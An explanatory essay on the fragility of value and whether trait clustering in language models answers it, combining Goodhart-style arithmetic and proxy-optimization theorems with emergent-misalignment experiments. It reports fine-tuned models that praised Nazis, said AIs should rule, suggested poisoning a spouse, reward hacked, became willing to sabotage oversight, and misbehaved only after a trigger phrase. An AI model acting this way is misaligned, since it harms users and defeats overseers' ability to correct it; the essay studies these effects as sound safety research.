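# Does the clustering of good traits in language models answer the fragility of value worry?

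## The fragility of value and the finding that good traits cluster

The fragility of value is the thesis that slightly different value systems lead to very different outcomes when a powerful agent optimizes hard for each of them. It comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. If the thesis is true, a superintelligent machine with almost the right values could still produce a future that people would find close to worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in 2009, years before large language models existed.

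Since 2025, experiments have found that good traits in language models tend to cluster, as do bad ones, so training on one trait changes many others. This seems to count against Yudkowsky's worry, and some readers took it as a sign that developers need not get every value right separately. Whether it answers him depends on how much of the detail of human values comes with the general goodness.

### Yudkowsky's argument

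Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use when they revise their morals. He anticipates the objection that this is parochial, and replies that he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pursuits he could never understand. He thinks the future will look like that if things go right, but expects it to be dull if the inheritance breaks.

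Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom, the human wish not to repeat the same thing over and over. He imagines that a mind with almost all human values except this one might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might know exactly which feelings people enjoy but not care whether they are about anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third mind could care about real discoveries and friendships but not value conscious experience, and fill the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this last case is possible.

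The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives the standard argument that a superintelligence would not necessarily see endless repetition as a mistake. Humans call such a goal dumb by human standards, and a mind with other standards has no reason to agree. Yudkowsky argues that boredom need not be universal just because it is useful. He distinguishes instrumental values, which an agent holds as means to something else, from terminal values, which it holds for their own sake. Any competent agent needs to explore its options for a while, but once it has explored enough, it does best by its own standards to settle on the best option found and repeat it. Wanting continued novelty for its own sake is a quirk that evolution happened to give humans.

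The essay mostly asserts this conclusion rather than proving it. Yudkowsky says the full defence runs through about three quarters of his earlier blog posts. His claim is also more limited than its reputation suggests. He holds that more than one human value, though not every one, is important enough that losing it alone would ruin everything. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as his top three, while calling any such list a fool's errand. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few things, which leaves a fair amount of room for its other values to differ from human ones.

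The telephone number comparison, which people often attach to the 2009 essay, comes from MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to Yudkowsky, and a goal system that is 90% right need not deliver 90% of the value. This version also changes the boredom example slightly. The aliens do have boredom, but much less than humans, and they use most of their computing power to repeat one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. So a value with the wrong weight can do damage, just as a missing value can.

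The analogy assumes part of what it illustrates, though. The digits of a phone number only work together, whereas an address book that has lost one entry is still nearly as useful as before. The fragility thesis requires a separate argument that human values, or at least some of them, are like the digits rather than the entries.

### Complexity is a different claim

Complexity of value is the claim that no small set of simple rules can capture what humans care about. The formal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Yudkowsky's article *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, adventure and just distribution. Attempts to reduce the list to one item tend to fail once an agent pursuing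 that item has enough power. An agent that cares only about happiness and has little power might well give people a bit more freedom, because freer people are often happier. With unlimited power, it would have no use for freedom, because it could produce more happiness by creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

A thing can be complex without being fragile. A photograph takes millions of bytes to store, but a viewer will hardly notice if a few of them are wrong. A phone number is very short, yet one wrong digit makes it useless. In Yudkowsky's article, the fragility claim is that keeping only 950 bytes of an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness may preserve 0% of the value rather than 95%.

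The complexity of human values was mainly a problem for anyone who hoped to write them down as code. A language model learns a great deal about human values from human writing, so nobody has to write the specification. Fragility is still a problem. The article already raised the worry that training data might never contain the cases needed to settle every detail, and that it would be very bad if 50 of the 1,000 bytes stayed ambiguous.

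The article also predicts that an AI trained to act well on problems A, B and C may act badly on an unfamiliar problem D. The newer experiments give some evidence against this. Yudkowsky makes the prediction because he thinks morality has no simple core, unlike the skill of finding out what is true. The core of that skill is roughly "prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence", which is why brains that evolved to find fruit trees could later work out general relativity.

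### How language models come to have traits

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. In pre-training, developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well how books, articles, code and forum threads continue. Predicting text well requires modeling people. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. The paper uses the word "persona" for a character that a model has learned to simulate.

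Next, in post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to make products and researchers to run experiments.

According to Marks and colleagues, each training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is, and training in effect shifts the model towards the sort of character that would have written that reply. In one non-moral example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then also stated that the United States has 38 states. A writer who uses those bird names probably lived in the nineteenth century, so the model took on other traits of that period too. On this view, traits cluster in the model because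 they go together in the people and characters of the training text. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and whether it will hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

Researchers can also look for traits inside the model. The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A direction is a pattern in those numbers (a vector) that tracks a trait. Adding the pattern to the activations or subtracting it changes how the model behaves. OpenAI researchers found a pattern that becomes more active when a model misbehaves after training on wrong answers, and they could make the model less or more aligned by turning it up or down.

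Two traits correlate across models when models that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Correlation is usually measured from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. If many traits correlate, a statistician can summarize them with a factor, a single number for each model that predicts part of its score on every trait. In school, for example, pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, though plenty are good at mathematics and poor at French.

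*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on tests of traits such as factuality, flattery and scheming. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is small but clearly above the range of −0.019 to 0.029 expected by chance. One shared component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% by chance, but more than two thirds of the variation lies outside it. Some of the shared component may reflect general progress, since later models in a company's series tend to improve on many tests at once.

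### The finding and its reception

Training experiments give stronger evidence than correlations because researchers change one thing and see what else changes. Models that learn one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, often behave badly in unrelated settings too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues instead rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic conversations, and it then beat a comparable model on 44 of 53 alignment tests outside the training data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn a narrow bad behaviour on its own, but that the general version is more stable and efficient.

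In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) collected reactions in the days after the insecure-code result came out. Maxwell Tabarrok reasoned that if good behaviours correlate, developers can train for them in specific circumstances and get good behaviour widely. Daniel Eth thought the result might allow for more robustly good AI. Yudkowsky called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far, though he did not expect it to carry over to superintelligence. Others disagreed. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind had long assumed that developers could make models helpful and harmless, so he saw the result as bad news because it showed that training can generalize in ways nobody intended.

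If goodness were one thing inside a model, as the optimistic reading holds, training a few good traits would also produce the others. A developer would then not leave out an essential value, which is the failure the fragility worry is about.

### Valence and precision

That reading conflates two properties of a value system, valence and value precision. Valence is the broad good-or-bad quality that many traits share. Value precision is how closely a system's values match the intended ones in content and relative weight, beyond having the right valence. A precise system has every important value and makes the right trade-offs among them. Mowshowitz draws nearly the same distinction, writing that it is easier to get something "superficially, generically 'good'" than something that is good "in precise particular ways." He thinks which matters more depends on whether people can use the first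 to achieve the second.

People who share the same good traits often weigh values differently. Suppose two sisters are deciding how to care for their 84-year-old father, who has begun to fall. Both love him, and both are honest and patient. One wants him in a care home, where someone will always be near. The other wants him to stay in his own house, because he has said he would rather fall there than be safe anywhere else. A test of kindness would not tell the sisters apart, but they differ in how much weight they give to his safety against his independence. While neither has much power, this difference is tolerable, because the father can object and the sisters can compromise. But someone who could arrange every detail of his life to maximize safety, and who gave his independence slightly too little weight, might leave him with no independence at all.

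Yudkowsky's own examples are compatible with a nice mind. In the boredom case, a mind that lacks boredom could be full of sympathy and still give everyone the same perfect afternoon forever. Showing that a model is nice therefore does not yet contradict the fragility thesis, which predicts that value would be lost even if the model were nice.

The quality that good traits share in current models may be coarse. Mowshowitz notes that the models in the insecure-code experiment said whatever sounded most evil rather than being bad strategically. He also points out that people's sense of goodness is unreliable in places. For example, their core intuitions tend to treat trade and profit as bad, which he considers a mistake. A model that learns a general sense of goodness from human writing could learn such mistakes too. It could also give too much weight to social consensus, as the online supplement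 to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests.

But training might also make the model's values precise, at least in part. Nearly every person and character in the training text gets bored. If training selects a whole human-like persona, as Marks and colleagues propose, that persona probably includes a taste for novelty, and the model is then more likely to give a value the wrong weight than to lack it entirely.

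Evidence can help show whether a model's values are precisely right only if a nice model with slightly wrong values would have produced a different result. A training experiment meets this condition if it measures something on which nice characters disagree, such as how to weigh safety against independence, and finds that training on other good traits moved the model towards the intended balance. Lower rates of deception or sabotage do not meet it, since a nice model with slightly wrong values would also score well. A direction in a model's internal representations that separates kind from cruel characters is evidence about how the model distinguishes good from bad. Evidence about precision would require representations that distinguish one decent set of priorities from another and that govern what the model does.

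Value elicitation, which infers what a model values from its choices, comes closer if the choices set one good against another. The trade-offs would have to stay stable when the wording changes and match a standard fixed in advance. Even then, they would cover only the kinds of situations the researchers thought to ask about. Optimization experiments can go further by searching hard for whatever a model rates as best and then checking whether the top-rated results are actually good. That check needs a measure of value independent of the model's ratings, and nobody has one they could fully trust for the cases that worry Yudkowsky most.

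## How small errors in values become large losses: the theory

A small error in an agent's values can cause almost no loss or a total loss, depending on the kind of error, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Dividing a budget among ten goods

Suppose that a good life consists of ten things, among them friendship, health, knowledge and novelty, and that all ten matter equally. An agent has a fixed budget to divide among them. Write xᵢ for the amount it spends on good i and wᵢ for that good's true weight, which is 0.1 for each. Let the value of the result be

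Σ wᵢ ln(xᵢ).

The logarithm means that every good has diminishing returns. Doubling spending on friendship from £1 to £2 adds as much value as doubling it from £1,000 to £2,000.

An agent with the right weights spends a tenth of the budget on each good. An agent with different weights vᵢ, which also add up to 1, spends the share vᵢ on good i. It falls short of the best possible result by

Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ).

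The budget does not appear in this formula, so an agent running a galaxy falls short by the same amount as one running a household. An agent with the right weights would have to waste a share 1 − e^(−L) of its budget to do as badly as an agent with a loss of L.

Suppose the agent gives one good a weight of 0.08 and another 0.12, when both should be 0.1. Each weight is wrong by a fifth, but the loss is the same as wasting 0.4% of the budget. If all ten weights are wrong by a fifth, five too high and five too low, the loss rises to 2%. Larger errors about a single good cause larger losses. The table shows these losses for an agent that divides the remaining weight equally among the other nine goods.

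| Weight the agent gives one good (correct weight 0.1) | Equivalent share of the budget wasted |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 31% |
| 0.000001 | 65% |
| 0 | all of it |

The agent must undervalue friendship a hundredfold to do as much damage as it would by wasting nearly a third of the budget. At a weight of zero the loss has no limit, but this is because the logarithm makes every good indispensable, so no amount of health can make up for having no friendship. If value grew with the square root of spending instead, other goods could partly make up for a missing one, and an agent that ignored one of the ten goods completely would do only as badly as one that wasted 10% of the budget.

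An agent has linear values if the thousandth unit of a good counts for as much as the first. Such an agent spends its whole budget on the good it ranks top. If it gives friendship a weight of 0.101 and each of nine other goods slightly less than 0.1, it spends everything on friendship. People whose own values were linear would lose little by this, because a slightly wrong agent can only pick a good that is nearly as valuable as the best one. But people with diminishing returns would lose much more, because they would get only one of the ten goods. Yudkowsky's future of one endlessly repeated experience is an outcome of this kind. The agent that builds it may value a single experience almost correctly and go wrong only in counting the billionth repetition as much as the first.

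*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019), however, argues that going to an extreme is not always a mistake. Armstrong imagines a robot that gets a reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares, but is uncertain which one. If it can never find out, and the reward per turn never diminishes, it does best to stay on the likelier square forever. Armstrong thinks this behaviour looks alarming because people have not managed to include something important that they implicitly know about the rewards, such as diminishing returns.

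### When an agent leaves a good out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the table's last row. In their model, the world has attributes that people want more of, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot optimizes a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want, and this proxy includes only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something in its proxy, so the optimization would not have settled.

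The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing the proxy has arbitrarily bad results for people, whichever attributes the proxy includes. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough, and moving the world far in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to meet the second condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimizes, overall value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of these attributes.

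Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are not quite the right ones. They exclude any scale of value with a lowest point, although a bad proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. They also do not guarantee that people end up worse off than they began. In one of Neth's examples, people value happiness and beauty equally, and limited resources mean that 2^happiness + 2^beauty cannot exceed 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, the total drops from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, though the best possible total was about 6.6.

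So the harm depends on how much people had to lose. Neth proposes a simpler condition: some good outside the proxy matters so much that any world with the minimum of it would be worse than the present one. Yudkowsky makes roughly this claim about sympathy, boredom and consciousness. This is a claim about what people value, so no theorem about optimization can establish it.

A proxy can also include everything people value and still get the trade-offs wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies agents that want more of every good that people want, but may trade one good for another at the wrong rate. With enough power, such an agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where getting more of one good means accepting less of another. The frontier can include very bad outcomes, and for each of them there is an agent of this kind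 that would choose it. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The theorem seems to count against the hope that having all the right values is enough, but it allows the exchange rates to be wrong by any amount. It therefore does not conflict with the budget example, where weights that were wrong by a fifth caused very little loss.

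### Choosing the best of a million options

The agent in the budget example knew exactly what it was buying. A more realistic agent would also misjudge particular options. Suppose it must choose among a million plans, and its scores for the plans have a correlation of 0.9 with their true values.

If the true values and the errors both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of the million plans is about 4.9 standard deviations better than average, and the plan with the highest score is about 4.4 standard deviations better. An agent with perfect knowledge would do equally well choosing from about 100,000 plans, so the agent loses little by using the imperfect score.

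The result is very different if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth has heavy tails, since many people are a thousand times as rich as the average person, while height has light tails, since nobody is even ten times as tall as average. Suppose the correlation is still 0.9 but the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve. The largest of a million errors is then typically around 30 standard deviations of true value. No plan's true value is that far above average, so the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error. On average, it is only about 0.1 standard deviations better than a plan picked at random.

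The same score would have worked well with a hundred plans. The largest error would usually have been about 1.5 standard deviations, and the best plan would have been about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. Someone who tested the score on a few hundred plans would probably have found little wrong with it.

Goodhart's law is the general name for such failures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains two that matter here. Regressional Goodhart is the ordinary loss from using a proxy that correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search goes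 beyond the range in which the correlation held, into cases that behave very differently. It is harder to anticipate because the proxy can work well until the search is wide enough. The heavy-tailed score has much the same practical effect, although its errors follow one distribution throughout.

Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for the fragility of value that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has found. As he describes it in *An even deeper atheism*, slightly wrong values may correlate well with the right ones over familiar possibilities, but a superintelligence searches a much larger space, where the correlation may break down. If it does, we should expect the outcome the superintelligence ranks highest to be no better than a random point in that space, and a random arrangement of matter is worthless. He adds that the argument is far from airtight without an account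 of when and why the correlation breaks down.

### When harder selection stops helping

Whether small errors become large losses depends in large part on the tails of the errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that score well on a reward model learned from people's ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence has the same form as the loss in the budget example, but it compares the probabilities that the trained and original models give to possible outputs.

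Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty offers no guarantee if the errors in the reward have heavy tails. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward, at almost no penalty, while being no more useful than the original, by occasionally producing an answer that the reward model scores far too highly. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, true value rises without limit as the penalty is loosened. They prove a similar contrast for an agent that accepts any option above a threshold score and keeps raising that threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than it does, the accepted options eventually become no better than average.

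The word "catastrophic" in the title thus means that the optimization achieves nothing. How bad that is depends on the starting point. For a chatbot, the starting point is the original model, which may give decent answers, whereas in Carlsmith's argument it is a random arrangement of matter.

Independence is a demanding assumption. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the score is accurate for very good and very bad options and has normally distributed errors only for options close to average. Its errors average zero at every level of true value. Yet once the score threshold is high enough, nearly all the options above it are mediocre ones with large positive errors, so raising it further no longer finds better options. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains why hard optimization against reward models has made answers worse in practice, even though the two reward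 models they tested seemed to have light tails.

Dependence between true value and error can also make the result worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and find both good and bad cases. When true value and error are both normally distributed and true value varies more, stricter selection keeps raising true value, even if the two are correlated. They call this case benign because selecting by the score still yields good options, though the score becomes almost useless for ranking the very best against each other. In their strong case, the errors have heavy tails and the largest ones tend to belong to the worst options,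 so stricter selection drives true value towards its minimum.

### How bad the worst small error can be

A powerful enough agent can bring about the worst possible outcome even if its proxy for human value is accurate almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues prove this for any continuous measure of human value over a bounded world. They add a very thin spike to the true measure at the worst state, so that the agent rates this state above all others. The spike can be thin enough that the proxy passes any test that samples states at random. In their simplest example, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction. It agrees with people about three of the four possible settings, but gives its top rating to the one that makes two trains crash.

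The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show how likely training is to produce one. They call their construction unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk requires knowing which value functions training tends to produce, and a general preference for simple functions is not enough to determine that.

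*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a small error that could arise more easily. When Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. A system that learns from her choices can mistake the second case for the first, and so come to value eating vegetables for its own sake rather than as a means to health.

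In their example, an agent mostly waits in an ordinary state that gives no reward. Occasionally it can move into a preparatory state, which gives a reward of -1 per step, and from there to a goal with a large reward, after which it has to wait again. If the large reward is 100 and the wait is about 1,000 steps, an agent with the right values passes quickly through preparation and averages about 0.1 per step. But if the agent has learned to value preparation at 5 per step, because preparation leads to something good, it does best by its own standards by preparing forever. Its true reward is then -1 per step, the worst possible result.

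Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, has the same result if the reward is large enough and the wait long enough. The example requires that the agent can reach the real goal only rarely but can stay in the unpleasant preparatory state indefinitely.

### Do learned values have errors like these?

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, with observing that Yudkowsky's examples of slight differences in values all remove something like boredom or consciousness altogether. Grace thinks that people make such errors when they write values down by hand, and that a model that learned values from many examples would go wrong in other ways. She compares this to describing a face. A person might forget to mention nostrils, but a model trained on photographs produces faces that are slightly off and still very much like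 faces.

In terms of the budget example, Grace expects learned values to have weights of 0.08 or 0.12 where the correct weight is 0.1, rather than zeros, which would be a large improvement. But producing a typical face only requires staying close to the training examples. Finding the image that a model rates as the most face-like of all possible images is harder, because the search favors images the model overrates. Grace's comparison therefore answers the problem of missing goods well, but the problem of heavy tails less well.

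She also doubts that an AI would suddenly take over with its values fixed forever. If AI systems instead gained influence gradually while people could still correct them, the outcome would depend on whether people corrected the errors faster than that influence grew. Companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from what people want, and laws and social pressure keep them roughly in check.

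In a review of Grace's argument, Alex Turner describes fragility as how sensitive the value of the outcome is to a slight change in an important agent's goals, with everything else left the same. That sensitivity depends on the rest of the system. A superintelligent maximizer might ruin the world with a flawed goal that would do little harm in a mild optimizer, such as one that picks at random from the best tenth of its options. Similarly, a recommendation system does less damage in a society already good at managing such systems. Turner thinks many disagreements about whether value is fragile are really about what kind of AI people will build and how much power it will have.

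One reply to Turner was that people can study the goals separately if they say what they mean by a small difference. The examples above use several meanings. Weights that are wrong by a fifth are close to the correct ones in a way that limits the damage. A score with a correlation of 0.9 is close on average, and the spike is close except in a tiny region, but neither kind of closeness limits the damage when an agent searches for the maximum.

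### The same argument between people

Carlsmith points out that the argument from extremal Goodhart applies to people as well as machines, because people's values also differ. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that have no connection to reality. Yudkowsky regards both futures as close to worthless. If slight differences are fatal under strong optimization, these friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a misaligned AI would be. Two people who both want to maximize pleasure might be equally dangerous to each other if their ideas of perfect pleasure differed slightly. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that a person should not trust anyone else with great power, or even their own future self, whose values might have changed a little.

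According to Carlsmith, nobody has defended the strong and convenient assumption that people would agree if they thought about their values for long enough. He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share stops in the middle of a city and then separate. Nearly all moral systems approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but they recommend completely different things in extreme cases.

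Carlsmith does not accept the extreme conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than an AI that cared only about paperclips. He suggests that if the argument fails between people, the reasons might show where it also fails for AI. The budget example gives one possible reason. Suppose the two sisters who disagree about their father's care each give 60% of the weight to the value they favour, safety or independence, and 40% to the other. If both have logarithmic values, each loses as much by letting the other decide everything as she would by wasting 8% of the resources. But if the sister who favours safety had linear values, she would spend everything on safety and nothing on their father's independence. So people with different priorities may be fairly safe under each other's control as long as they all believe in diminishing returns. Carlsmith also gives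 the reason that people have rarely had to rely on each other's values alone, because no one has had that much power.

### Which errors to look for in a language model

Moderately wrong weights are the least worrying error, as long as the model gives every important good some weight and its values have diminishing returns. It would be much worse if the model left out a good that nothing else can replace, if its values were linear where people's are not, or if it greatly overrated a few rare options and searched widely enough to find them.

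The clustering of good traits is mainly relevant to the first of these dangers, because a model with a whole human-like persona is unlikely to lack a common human value entirely.

Clustering is much weaker evidence about linear values. An agent with linear values and one with diminishing returns can make the same choices when the amounts at stake are small. Both might give up an evening's work to see a friend, and they start to disagree only when one good is plentiful and the linear agent still wants more of it. Everyday moral dilemmas rarely reach that point, so a model could answer all of them well and still have linear values. Rare overrated options are also hard to detect with ordinary tests, because a random sample will almost never contain one, but a search for the highest score is likely to find one.

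## Experiments that train models on bad behaviour

Jan Betley and Owain Evans of the non-profit Truthful AI, with several colleagues, discovered how strongly bad traits cluster while studying how well language models can describe themselves. They trained a model to write insecure code and asked it to rate its own alignment with human values, and it gave itself 40 out of 100. They then asked it about other things and found changes that nothing in the training data mentioned. They published the result in February 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

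### The insecure-code experiment

The training data consisted of 6,000 short exchanges. In each one a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers removed comments and anything else that referred to security. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on this data, then asked them open questions that had nothing to do with code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned models praised the Nazis, said that AIs should rule the world, and suggested that a user who was tired of their husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

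A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and most later studies use a similar rule. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and 5.9% of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance. Before fine-tuning, it almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer misaligned answers, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time.

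The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two controls that help narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training data asked for it for educational purposes. So the misalignment depends on whether the code looks like something a malicious or careless assistant would write, and not on the flawed code alone.

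The effect also differs from jailbreaking, in which a model stops refusing harmful requests. One of *Nature*'s referees argued that the result was unsurprising, because other researchers had already shown that a single direction controls refusal. The referee suggested that narrow training might switch refusal off. Betley and colleagues replied in the *Peer Review File* that refusal is a separate matter, because their model gave malicious answers even to harmless questions and jailbroken models behaved quite differently in the same tests. According to The Decoder, the insecure-code model also rejected harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken one did.

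"Emergent Misalignment" also reports a similar result without code. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, which produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 1488. They then trained another model on the sequences without the instruction. That model became misaligned too, though mainly when questions resembled the training data in format. Training on numbers from a model given a benign instruction, or none, had no such effect.

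Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the respondents rated the actual results highly surprising. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Anna Soligo and colleagues, treats this as experts failing to predict how models generalize. That failure should make people cautious about any confident forecast, including an optimistic one, of what else a model will learn from a given set of examples.

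### Stronger and more realistic versions

Insecure code was an awkward tool for studying the effect because even the best open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent answers a third of the time. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. All nine models they tested, from three families, became misaligned, including one with only half a billion parameters. The misalignment also spread beyond the subject of the training data, since 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on extreme sports had nothing to do with sport.

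A commenter on that work doubted that the misalignment was "broad". On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the insecure-code GPT-4o was hardly more misaligned than the jailbroken version, at 5.7% against 5.2% by the commenter's figures. The new datasets produced higher rates of misalignment, but those models were trained on bad advice and then mostly tested with requests for advice. Turner and colleagues answered that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending the murder of a husband is a large step, even if both are advice. The commenter's point still limits how much the 40% figure shows about breadth, because the tests were closer to the training data than in the original experiment.

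In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI found the same kind of spread from many other subjects. A model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. The spread also occurred in reinforcement learning, where a model learned from a grader that rewarded wrong answers rather than from examples.

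Developers are unlikely to reward wrong answers on purpose, but they may do so by accident. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products can make a model misaligned more generally. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* recounts that they could prevent this broader misalignment by changing the prompts. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training to do the bad thing, so that doing it is no longer a sign of bad character. It works for much the same reason as the educational control.

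Training a model to reward hack sometimes produces only some of the other bad traits in the cluster. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a model on reward hacking in real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. If badness were a single quantity, all of the model's bad traits should have increased.

### Why models learn the general lesson

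A model could fit the medical data perfectly by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving well everywhere else, but it usually does not. In an April 2025 talk on emergent misalignment, Evans suggested that this is because each bad reply shifts the assistant towards a more malicious character, much as Marks and colleagues describe, and nothing in the data rewards it for staying good elsewhere.

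Soligo and colleagues tested how hard it is to train a model to be bad only at medicine. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not work. They succeeded by penalizing any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model also behaves badly outside medicine. For a change of the same size in the model, the general solution fitted the training data better. It also lost less accuracy when they disturbed it slightly, and had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text. Soligo acknowledges in slides on the work that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that nobody has yet used them to predict how a new dataset will generalize.

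Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also searched for a better-behaved solution. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice, but found no run that fitted the data equally well and was clearly better aligned. Models can nevertheless learn to confine bad behaviour to certain conditions when the training data contain it only under those conditions. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, and it was misaligned only when the phrase appeared.

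### How researchers find and test a direction

If training on medicine, finance and sport all shifts the same broad trait, the shift might look the same inside the model. To check this, researchers record a model's activations while it processes misaligned answers and while it processes aligned ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, the activations at one point in the text and one layer of the model are a list of 5,120 numbers. Write **b** for the average list over the misaligned answers and **g** for the average over the aligned ones. The misalignment direction is

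**v** = **b** − **g**.

One test adds a multiple of **v** to the activations of a model that nobody has trained to misbehave. If **v** matters, the model should start giving misaligned answers. The other test takes a misaligned model and removes the part of each activation **h** that lies along **v**, replacing **h** with

**h** − (**h**·**v** / **v**·**v**) **v**.

If the model relies on that direction to misbehave, its answers should improve. Careful researchers repeat both tests with random directions, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

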